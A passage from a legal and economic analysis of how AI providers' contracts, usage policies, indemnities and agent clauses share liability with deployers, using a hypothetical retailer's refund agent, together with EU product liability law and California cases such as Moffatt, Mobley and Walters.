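| No indemnity | $3,000 | $2,800 | On |
| Indemnity without conditions | $0 | $1,000 | Off |
| Indemnity only if the filter is on | $3,000 | $1,000 | On |

The filter prevents $1,200 of expected loss for $1,000, so it is worth having. The retailer would switch it off under an unconditional indemnity but keep it on under the conditional one. The conditional indemnity may make the incentive too strong, because the retailer would keep the filter even if it cost $2,900 a year, much more than the loss it prevents. This is a drawback of all-or-nothing conditions, although it hardly matters when the filter is cheap.

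The indemnity also gives the provider more reason to reduce the risk. The provider now bears the remaining $1,800 a year for each retailer of this kind, or $18 million across 10,000 of them. If it could halve the risk by removing duplicate texts from its training data or improving the filter, it would save $9 million a year. Without the indemnity, its customers would get that saving, and the provider would benefit only through its reputation and fewer lawsuits against itself. The indemnity puts the loss on the company that chooses the training data and builds the filter, while the retailer still has a reason to use the filter.

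The arrangement works best when the condition is easy to check. A filter setting, for example, probably leaves a record. Whether a retailer "should have known" that a paragraph was likely to infringe is a much vaguer question, and once a claim arrives, the provider has a $300,000 incentive to answer it against the retailer.

Vague exclusions weaken both sides' incentives. If there is a 50% chance that the provider will refuse to pay a retailer that did everything right, the retailer's gain from keeping the filter on falls from $2,000 a year to $1,100. The provider's expected bill falls from $18 million to $9 million, so it gains less from cleaning up its training data.

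Outsiders will have trouble finding out how often providers refuse to indemnify a customer. A retailer that disputed its cover with Anthropic would go to a single arbitrator, not a court. When Anthropic accepts a claim, it runs the defence, and the public record of the lawsuit need not show who paid.

The provider may also be unable to pay. Zuva compared the possible scale of these claims to asbestos litigation, in which a company can face so many similar claims at once that it goes bankrupt. An adverse ruling about one model's training data could affect every customer who uses that model.

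### Counting copies in the training data

The retailer can't see the training data, so it can't tell whether a paragraph is new or copied from a guide it has never read. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026), a computer science paper about copyright, argues that users have no feasible general way to be confident that an output doesn't infringe. Making them pay for copying they can't avoid is unfair and doesn't prevent the copying.

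Cohen considers OpenAI's exclusions for modified output and unauthorised inputs sensible, but expects them to be difficult to apply because someone might have to reconstruct which tools and prompts the customer used to make the final text. Cohen proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides would examine the data and testify.

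The rule comes from a mathematical definition of copyright protection. In a hypothetical "clean room", the user works with a model trained without a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A careful user would very rarely produce something substantially similar to that work there, and β is the chance of doing so. A training method offers clean-room protection if every user with a low β also has a low chance, κ, of copying the work with the real model.

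Cohen proves that one kind of training achieves this under two conditions. The provider must use differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single item can influence the model very much. The data must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. For N copyrighted works, the guarantee is then:

κ ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

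ε and δ measure how much influence a single item can have. With ε at 5, δ at zero and 200,000 works, the user's clean-room risk, β, is multiplied by about 30 million. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. Even at one in a billion, the formula guarantees only that the chance of copying is below about 3%, and at one in a million it guarantees nothing. Cohen's own example pairs a 10% risk with a β of about one in a million, but the formula requires about three in a billion. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest and expects that further assumptions could improve it considerably.

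The data requirement is a more serious obstacle. Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch, because parodies, excerpts and adaptations all count as copies of the original. Building one with tens of thousands of items looks feasible, though expensive, and could be enough to fine-tune an existing model.

As a contract term, the rule would sometimes help the retailer. If the publisher's guide appeared on 400 websites and the provider trained on all of them, the provider would pay, and no one would have to argue about product links. The provider could decide how much to spend on removing duplicates and how much risk to keep. It could also pass some of the risk to its data suppliers.

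If the guide appeared only once, the retailer would pay. That is defensible when differential privacy has limited the influence of a single copy. It is much harder to justify when the model was trained without differential privacy, because the model may have memorised a text after training on it once. The retailer would then pay for copying that it could neither predict nor prevent.

Cohen's rule also places no conditions on the user. A retailer could switch off the filter, or ask for the publisher's guide by name, and still be covered if the guide appeared often enough in the data. That makes the rule easier to apply than OpenAI's exclusions, but it removes the deployer's incentive to take care. A provider could keep most of that incentive by adding one condition that both sides can check, such as leaving the filter on.

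## Reading the usage policy, the customer's indemnity and the agent clauses

The output indemnity moves one kind of loss to the provider. The usage policy, the customer's own indemnity and the agent clauses move losses to the customer, and they reinforce each other. A retailer that breaks the usage policy can lose access to the model and some of its legal protection, and may have to pay for lawsuits against the provider. The agent clauses can make the retailer responsible for a breach even when the model made the mistake.

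### How usage policies replaced product review

According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers used to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making them wait. Two weeks later it stopped requiring developers to register applications at all, and said it would monitor for violations instead. Developers could launch faster, but OpenAI no longer routinely looked at a product before the public used it.

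Usage policies were common by April 2024, when *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a Stanford analysis by Klyman, compared those of 30 developers. The policies typically banned fraud, harassment, disinformation and malware, and eight also prohibited legal, medical or financial advice. Klyman wrote that developers were shielding themselves from liability for misuse, and warned that some users could not meet the duties the policies gave them. For example, a distressed person who asks a chatbot for help with their mental health may break a ban on self-harm content.

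OpenAI and Anthropic now allow their models to be used for professional advice under certain conditions. OpenAI lets a business offer a tool that gives tailored advice that requires a licence, as long as a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's list of conditions is longer and more exact.

### What the retailer has to do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including the retailer and its shoppers. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Most of its bans concern things an honest shop would never do, such as building weapons or writing malware. A few rules are more relevant to the retailer, which can't use the model to write fake reviews and must tell shoppers they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the chat window.

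Anthropic sets extra duties in eleven high-risk areas, including credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved.

Refunds are not on the list, so the retailer's agent can approve them without review. But the retailer could easily enter a high-risk area if the model makes credit decisions, such as who gets an instalment plan, or employment decisions, such as which shifts warehouse staff work. An earlier Anthropic update limited these duties to consumer-facing outputs, which probably left out a staff rota, but the current policy has no such limit.

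The review duty also has an exception for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. If the retailer sold insurance against broken lamps, its agent could pay a claim in full without review where the law allows, but would need review to reject the claim or pay half of it. The exception fits the rules' purpose, which is to protect individuals, but it means the rules do little to protect the retailer from its own agent. If Anthropic added refunds to the list on the same terms, the bad weekend could still happen, because every wrong refund favoured the shopper.

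OpenAI's shorter rule, in force since 20 November 2026, bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It covers transactions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, and financial activities are among the sensitive areas. A $50 refund is probably too small to count, but refusing a $2,000 refund might count. OpenAI's wording adapts more easily to new products, while Anthropic's list makes it much easier for the retailer to tell whether it needs a reviewer.

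xAI's consumer terms set a similar limit on high-stakes automated decisions that affect safety or legal rights, according to Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty. It mapped the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in April 2026.

### What a breach costs

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or terminate it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. The figure does not separate businesses from individuals, so it is of little use to the retailer in judging its own risk. It is still more than most developers disclosed in 2023, when Stanford researchers found that only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them, as Klyman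 reports.

Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend the retailer if it reasonably believes that the retailer "or any User" is breaking the policy. One shopper who uses the chat window to write phishing emails could therefore give Anthropic grounds to take the whole agent offline. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would instead first ask the customer to suspend the offending user, and would suspend the user itself only if the customer failed to act promptly. OpenAI also offers an appeal against policy enforcement.

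If a suspension lasted as long as the shutdown after the bad weekend, the retailer would lose about another $40,000 in profit. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, including lost profits. The threat of suspension gives the retailer a good reason to watch for abuse by shoppers. It does much less to prevent the agent's mistakes, because an agent that approves refunds too readily looks a lot like one working correctly, and the provider may not know that nobody returned the goods.

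The retailer can also lose its legal protection through a breach. Anthropic's output indemnity covers only use that complies with the terms, and it excludes claims to the extent they arise from the customer's breach. Because the usage policy forbids infringing intellectual property, a literal reading of that exclusion would defeat the indemnity. A literal reading of the exclusion for violations of law would do the same.

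OpenAI's performance warranty in 2025 similarly applied only to services "used in accordance with this Agreement". Suppose an update breaks the documented data format, and the retailer has also been approving instalment plans without human review. OpenAI could argue that the warranty no longer applies, even though the instalment plans have nothing to do with the broken format. An arbitrator might well require a connection between the two, as Anthropic's phrase "to the extent" already does.

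### Paying for claims against the provider

Suppose the agent gives the sister's address to the man she is hiding from. She sues Anthropic and wins $400,000. Anthropic's commercial terms let it make the retailer cover the judgment if the claim relates either to inputs or other data that the retailer or its shoppers supplied, or to use that breaks the usage policy, the service-specific terms or the restrictions on use.

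The address came from the retailer's order system, so the claim very likely relates to the retailer's data, and Anthropic may not need to prove any breach. If it did, it could cite the usage policy's ban on sharing personal information without consent. The retailer would answer that it never used the model to violate anyone's privacy and that the model made a mistake. But the policy makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions comply, including actions taken through connected systems, so Anthropic would have a fairly strong argument that the model's mistake was the retailer's breach.

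The retailer does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. These exceptions don't include ordinary carelessness, so if Anthropic released a poorly tested update that made the agent mishandle addresses, the retailer might still owe the full $400,000, unless the poor testing also broke a law or the contract.

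The $60,000 cap would not protect the retailer, because Anthropic lifts it for both sides' indemnities. Lifting it exposes them to very different risks, since Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, while the retailer's can cover injury, fraud, invasion of privacy or anything else a court might award damages for. An agent with access to addresses and a payment system is more likely to cause those harms than to infringe a patent.

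OpenAI's May 2025 agreement went further, requiring the customer to cover any claim related to its application, which here would include the retailer's agent. OpenAI would not have needed to show a breach or trace the address to the order system. The clause made no exception for claims caused by OpenAI's own misconduct. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 had required customers to cover claims about inputs, and the 2025 clause extended this to all customer content, including outputs. OpenAI replaced the 2025 agreement in January 2026, but indemnities still fall outside the cap.

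Some makers of coding tools go further. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, using the versions online in February 2026. Among these, the terms of Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require some form of indemnity. Docker, which sells tools for packaging and running software, has a clause specifically about agents, according to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*.

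| Company | Claims the customer covers even if it broke no rule | Claims the customer covers if it broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those related to inputs or other customer data | Those related to use against the usage policy, service-specific terms or use restrictions |
| Cursor | Those arising from content the customer submits | Those arising from unauthorised use or violations of law or others' rights |
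| OpenAI, May 2025 | Those related to the customer's application, inputs or outputs | Those related to any use that violates the agreement |
| JetBrains | Those relating to inputs, outputs or their combination with other data | Covered already if they relate to inputs or outputs |
| Docker | Those arising from an AI agent's actions | Covered already if they arise from an agent's actions |
| Replit | Any loss to Replit that results from the customer's use | Covered already |

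Replit's clause is the broadest. Treude quotes it as covering "any loss or damage" that results from use of the platform, so it does not seem to require a claim by a third party.

The narrower clauses have a sensible justification. The retailer chooses what data to send to the model, and Anthropic cannot check whether each address should be included. If the retailer uploaded a stolen customer list, Anthropic should not have to pay for the lawsuit. That justification is weaker when the data was proper and the model mishandled it, but a clause that covers every claim "related to" the data treats both situations alike. Anthropic would then have less to lose from a model that leaks addresses, at least while its customers can afford to pay.

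### Who answers for an agent's actions

OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 include a clause on "dots and related agentic features". This wording suggests that the clause is meant more for agents OpenAI supplies ready-made than for agents customers build on the API. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and is responsible for what it does and for any content it shares.

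The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, suitable limits, and review of the agent's actions and messages. If the retailer's office manager asks an agent for 500 cardboard boxes and it orders 5,000, the retailer is responsible for the purchase, and the clause does not provide for a refund from OpenAI. The retailer must monitor its accounts and promptly raise any error with the bank or payment provider.

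OpenAI's terms take the same approach to apps, which let ChatGPT exchange information with other companies' services. The user is solely responsible for actions taken through an app and uses it at their own risk.

Anthropic's consumer terms use "Actions" for things the service does, including manipulating software and interacting with other systems. As Treude notes, users accept those actions entirely at their own risk. The commercial terms have no separate category for actions, so the model's instruction to refund a card counts as an ordinary output.

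Other software vendors have started to write their own agent clauses. The following examples come from PromptArmor, which sells a service that tracks such changes and so has a reason to make them sound alarming. Docker disclaims liability for an agent's actions whether or not they were "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". By contrast, Splunk, which makes system-monitoring software, tells customers to review and approve its agents' actions but appears to stay responsible for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. A vendor can therefore ask for human oversight without disclaiming every fault in its product.

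The websites that agents visit also set rules. Chase, the American bank, holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The agent must also label all its traffic and disclose that it is an AI when asked. Suppose the retailer's bookkeeping agent logs in to a Chase account without the label. The retailer may then have broken Chase's terms, and it could also have broken Anthropic's ban on circumventing other platforms' terms.

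In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and owes that person loyalty. Loyal Agents reports that OpenAI's business agreement of January 2026 describes the company and its customer as "not legal partners or agents". xAI's enterprise terms contain a similar statement. These clauses make it hard for the retailer to argue that the provider owed it loyalty because the model was working on the retailer's behalf. The shopper never agreed to the clauses, so they don't settle whether the retailer must honour a promise the software made to the shopper.

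Loyal Agents also found that in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the providers all placed the risks of use on the user and accepted no duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no real difference. But a company that builds an agent on one of these models can promise its own customers more than the model provider promised the company.

Treude concludes that the coding tools' terms treat delegation as ordinary use. A programmer who accepts one suggested line of code has much the same responsibility for the result as one who leaves an agent to rewrite a whole system overnight. Treude thinks this made sense when the tools worked like autocomplete, but proposes dividing responsibility by stage: starting an action, approving the plan, carrying it out and putting the result into service. The retailer could then be responsible for its decision to let the agent issue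 refunds, and the provider for the model's failure to follow a clear refund policy.

The study is small and mostly concerns coding tools. For Anthropic, it uses the consumer terms, and one of its documents is a 2023 service level agreement. On its own, it would be weak evidence about the retailer's contract. But OpenAI's November 2026 agent clause and Anthropic's current usage policy both follow the rule Treude describes, and they apply well beyond programming.

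### Borrowing the position of a platform

These clauses resemble the terms of a website that hosts other people's videos or posts. In *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) argue that AI providers have deliberately adopted the position of such a platform. They studied the terms of 13 generative AI services between January and March 2023. The providers generally gave users both ownership of the outputs and the legal risk, and most moderated content or took it down on request, as a platform would.

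Lawmakers had sensible reasons to protect hosts from liability around 2000. A host could face unlimited claims over material it had not written, and it seemed unfair to hold it liable before anyone had complained. Edwards and colleagues point out that an AI provider is in a different position because its own model produces the content in response to the user's prompt. In their view, providers want a host's protection without the duties that European law now imposes on hosts, such as explaining their moderation decisions.

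The argument is now somewhat weaker on copyright, its main subject, because the large providers began to cover infringement claims against their business customers later in 2023. The paper also slightly overstates its original evidence. Its text says that every service made the user liable for infringement, but its table shows this for ten of the 13.

The objection to comparing the provider with a host is stronger for agents. When a retailer's agent approves a false refund, the provider's model produces the decision, and no shopper or employee has written it. The comparison still partly holds, because the retailer connected the model to its payment system and told it when to pay. The refund depended on both the provider and the retailer, but the contract makes the retailer alone responsible for it.

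Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which governs what people do with a model, from a model behaviour policy, which governs how the model itself should respond. Anthropic makes its usage policy part of the contract, so a customer who breaks it faces consequences, but Anthropic gives no matching warranty about the model's behaviour.

### Whether anyone can supervise an agent this fast

Treude observes that the coding tools' terms assume users can check the results, though checking gets harder as automation increases. The retailer's agent can approve a refund in about a second, which leaves little time for a person to check it.

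Suppose the agent makes 200 refunds on a normal day, and a clerk who earns $25 an hour needs two minutes to check each one against the order. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours a day and cost about $61,000 a year, slightly more than the retailer pays for the model. That is more than six times the average loss of $9,500 a year that the checks would avoid, and shoppers would have to wait for their money. The bad weekend's 3,000 extra refunds would have needed another 100 hours of checking.

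If the oversight duty meant reviewing every action, almost nobody could meet it without giving up the reason for having an agent. But OpenAI asks for oversight that suits the task, and the retailer has cheaper ways to provide that:

| Method | Approximate cost | Effect on the bad weekend |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk checks every refund before payment | $61,000 a year | Stops most wrong refunds but creates a long queue |
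| A clerk checks ten random refunds a day | $3,000 a year | Very likely reveals the fault on Saturday, if someone works that day |
| A person approves refunds over $100 | Depends on how many there are | May miss most of them, since the average was $50 |
| The payment software stops at $15,000 a day | A few hours of programming | Limits refunds to $30,000 over two days, instead of more than $150,000 |

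A normal day's refunds come to $10,000, so the $15,000 limit would rarely interrupt honest shoppers. Providers can fairly answer Treude's objection by saying that no one has to keep pace with the agent. The deployer decides what the agent may do, and only the deployer can build a limit into its own payment system.

A daily limit would not have protected the sister, because one message was enough to reveal where she lives. Having a clerk read every reply before it went out would have meant ending live chat. But the retailer could have kept recipients' addresses away from the agent and given it only the delivery status, which is all that most shoppers ask about. Here too, the best argument for making the deployer responsible is that it controls what the agent can access.

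That argument works for limits that the retailer's software enforces, but it is weaker for instructions. OpenAI expects users to give clear instructions as part of their oversight, but an instruction such as "never reveal a recipient's address" works only if the model follows it. The retailer can test the instruction a few hundred times, but it can't retrain the model, and an update may change how reliably the model obeys. Some agents also need the dangerous access to do their work. An agent that corrects delivery addresses has to see them, so the retailer has to rely partly on the model's behaviour, which no one has warranted.

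The word "appropriate" is also hard to apply in advance. Before the bad weekend, a retailer that spot-checked refunds every weekday might reasonably have thought its oversight was appropriate. Afterwards, the lack of a daily limit looks like an obvious failure. If an arbitrator found the oversight inadequate, the retailer would have broken the agreement. Under a customer indemnity like OpenAI's in 2025, that breach could make it responsible, without a cap, for third-party claims related to its use of the service.

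Anthropic already has a more precise rule for models that control equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce limits on things such as speed, force and temperature. Nobody has to approve each movement. Anthropic sets no equivalent rule for an agent that only moves money or data, although a spending limit in the payment software would restrict the agent in the same way that a speed limit restricts a robot arm.

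## Checking which losses the law will not let a contract move

Courts refuse to enforce some clauses even between the companies that agreed to them. How much a provider's terms protect it therefore depends on who is claiming and for what harm. An injured outsider never agreed to the terms and can usually ignore them. A consumer can challenge many of them, but the deployer is bound by most.

### Injured people in the European Union

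Suppose the retailer also sells in Germany. A shopper asks its agent which bulb to use in her new lamp, and the agent recommends a 100-watt bulb for a lamp designed for 40 watts. The lamp catches fire, injures her and destroys her furniture.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, contains new rules for this kind of claim. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products even if they took every care, and software counts as a product. The rules apply to products placed on the EU market, or first put into service there, after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.)

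Rules from 1985 still cover older products. A model released in November 2026 would stay under those rules unless a later update changed it enough to make it legally a new product. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), it used to be disputed whether software was a product.

Under the explanatory recitals in the final draft of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product however the customer gets it, including over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive therefore covers a model that customers use through an API.

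The shopper can probably sue both the retailer and the model provider. The retailer probably counts as the agent's manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product, even for their own use, or puts their own name on one. The provider made a component of the agent, the model, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Their liability is joint and several, so she can collect the full amount from either company and leave them to settle their shares between themselves.

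Using an AI tool probably doesn't make a business a manufacturer. Januschewsky thinks the new rules would not cover a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The retailer has done much more, since it connected a model to its order system, gave it instructions and offered the result to the public. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault. The retailer's agent is free to use, but the directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge.

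A retailer that builds a free, open-source model into its own product could face the claim alone. The directive applies to the retailer, but not to a developer that released the model outside any commercial activity.

Article 15 requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes liability towards the injured person, so neither the retailer's terms of sale nor the provider's cap protects against the shopper's claim. National laws can't set a financial ceiling either.

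### What the companies can still argue

A notice that the agent can make mistakes may affect how much safety the public expects, but the recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. As the manufacturer, the provider also remains liable for faults introduced by software updates within its control, even long after the model's release.

The provider has a better defence if the retailer designed the agent badly. A component maker is not liable if it proves the defect came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. The provider could argue that a well-designed agent would have checked the lamp's manual before answering. That argument would fail if the agent had the manual and the model misread it.

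A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defense is hard to make for false answers, because they are a well-known weakness of language models. It would be easier to make for a kind of failure that researchers had never seen.

The shopper normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once her claim looks plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if they don't comply. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

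It is less certain whether a wrong answer is a defect in software at all. The directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so the provider could compare the advice about the bulb to a misprint in a book. The shopper would reply that AI systems are expressly products and that the agent produced the advice by running its software. Her argument seems stronger, because the opposite view would leave most of the harm a chatbot can do outside the directive. But courts have not yet applied the directive, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that they will have to work out when software faults justify damages. There would be much less doubt about a defect if an agent switched on a shopper's internet-connected heater and started a fire.

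### Harms outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally, and damage to property unless the property is used only for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

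The directive excludes the retailer's $190,000 loss because the retailer is a company and because it lost only money. If the agent wrongly refuses a shopper a $50 refund, she has no claim under the directive either, although she can rely on her contract with the retailer.

The case of the woman with the lamp is more complicated. The leak of her address is a breach of privacy, so she would have to use data protection law for that. But if the man she is hiding from finds and injures her, the directive covers that kind of harm. The companies couldn't reduce their liability by pointing to his part in it, because a third party's act doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. She would still have to persuade a court that the disclosure was a safety defect and that it caused her injury.

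These gaps are large for AI agents, which mostly handle money, messages and decisions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed them and argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. Without new rules, people who lose money or privacy have to rely on contract, data protection law and each country's general rules on fault.

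### Which countries are ready

A directive sets goals that each member state must meet by passing its own law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports the status of those laws in all 27 states less than four months before the deadline.

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| National law complete | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
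| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted the new law, which its parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria published a draft and closed its consultation on 12 November, but on 4 December its parliament's website still showed no government bill.

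An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law. If Austria is late, an Austrian shopper might have to rely on the old law in the meantime. Austrian courts would have to interpret that law in line with the directive where possible, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. But countries can choose whether to excuse manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered, which is important for AI. Finland will continue to hold them liable, while Germany will generally continue to excuse them (Reed Smith notes an exception for genetic engineering). An AI provider could therefore be liable for an unexpected new kind of failure in Finland but not in Germany.

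### Consumers and unfair terms

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive has separately protected EU consumers since 1993. A standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance that disadvantages her. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury.

The broad disclaimers that Pandit and colleagues found in consumer chatbot terms may therefore be partly unenforceable in Europe. They can still save a provider money, because a consumer who believes a disclaimer may never make a claim.

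The same law prevents the retailer from copying the provider's terms into its own. Suppose the agent tells a German shopper that she can return a discounted rug, and the retailer then refuses to take it back. A clause that made her bear every risk of the agent's mistakes might well fail. The retailer would then have to accept the return, while the provider could rely on a similar disclaimer against the retailer.

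Businesses get much less protection from unfair terms than consumers do. German and British courts can strike out some unfair standard terms in contracts between businesses, but a contract that chooses California law usually avoids those rules.

### Whether the retailer can get past the cap in California

California law governs many of the providers' business contracts. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates contracts that aim to exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to others or violation of the law. For a long time it was unclear whether this also applied to a liability cap, which reduces a company's responsibility without removing it.

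The state's Supreme Court answered that question in April 2025, in a case brought by New England Country Foods, which had sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999 and later hired VanLaw to make it. New England alleged that it lost Trader Joe's as a customer because VanLaw secretly promised the chain a copy of the sauce. It sued VanLaw for $6 million in lost profits, plus punitive damages. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped damages at two years' revenue.

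In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), Justice Liu wrote for a unanimous court that a limit on damages for wilful injury is invalid, just as a complete release would be. This holds even when both sides are businesses that bargained over the clause. In the court's view, the legislature did not intend to let companies negotiate a price for deliberately injuring each other.

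The decision is narrow. The court assumed that VanLaw had committed a wilful wrong separate from any breach of contract, and left others to decide whether VanLaw had. It also confirmed that companies can limit what they owe for breaking a contract, even when they break it on purpose. The table applies the opinion, and the earlier cases it discusses, to a contract that caps liability at $60,000 and lists no exceptions to the cap.

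| Basis of the retailer's claim | Does the cap hold? | What else the retailer has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, even deliberate | Yes, unless the term is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair | The provider promised almost nothing about the model's behaviour |
| Ordinary negligence | Usually, except where the service affects the public interest | The economic loss rule |
| Gross negligence | Probably not | The economic loss rule, and the need for evidence of how the provider tested the model |
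| Fraud or wilful injury | No | Proof of a wrong separate from the breach of contract |
| Violation of a law | Probably not | The law has to give the retailer a claim for damages |

The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which prevents a party to a contract from suing for negligence or a similar wrong unless it shows some harm beyond a broken promise. The retailer complains that a service it paid for worked badly and cost it money, which is close to the typical case the rule excludes. In a 2012 dispute over a study of food-disinfection equipment, a California court accepted that a limit on damages can't block a claim for fraud, but it rejected the fraud claim because the plaintiff had shown only a breach of contract.

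The last row may not help the retailer either. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols, but it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to the California State Senate.

A provider that lied about its model would be in a much worse position. If it told the retailer that Friday's update had passed its refund tests when it knew the update had failed, it probably couldn't rely on a cap of one year's fees. Liu describes a 1966 case in which a company sold tomato seeds as early-maturing, although it knew that late-maturing ones were mixed in. The growers lost half a field. The warranty limited damages to the price of the seeds, but the court refused to apply the limit to a deliberate misrepresentation.

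OpenAI's written exception for gross negligence is a little less generous than it looks, because California law would probably impose a similar exception on Anthropic. The written exception still helps a retailer, who can point to the contract instead of having to persuade an arbitrator to apply the public policy behind section 1668. If the arbitrator gets the law wrong, courts rarely correct the mistake.

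### What courts have made of disclaimers and terms

The best-known case about a deployer's chatbot comes from Canada. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

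Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also relied on its terms but did not submit the relevant text, so *Moffatt* is weak evidence about whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. It is better evidence that a deployer is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

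California has since barred a version of the airline's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The retailer and the provider can both still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party, including each other, was partly at fault.

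*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether someone outside the contract can sue the software company directly instead of the deployer. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She did not find in either ruling that the software had discriminated.

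The July ruling depended on what the software allegedly did. If other courts follow it, a clause declaring that OpenAI and its customer are not each other's agents would give little protection against claims by people outside the contract. But a company that sells a general-purpose model is further from the hiring decision than Workday, and would have a better defence.

Disclaimers did help the provider in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025.

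Walters wasn't a party to OpenAI's terms in that conversation, and the disclaimers did not limit his rights by contract. They mattered because they affected whether a reasonable reader would take the output as fact. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he soon established that the story was false. Cason also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss of his own, so the disclaimers were only part of the reason his claim failed.

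This reasoning applies to statements, but much less to actions. A warning may lead a reader to doubt an accusation, but it doesn't help a woman whose address the agent has already revealed.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company is trying to use its terms more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied this in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It argued that Adam had broken its terms, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited the terms' limit on its liability.

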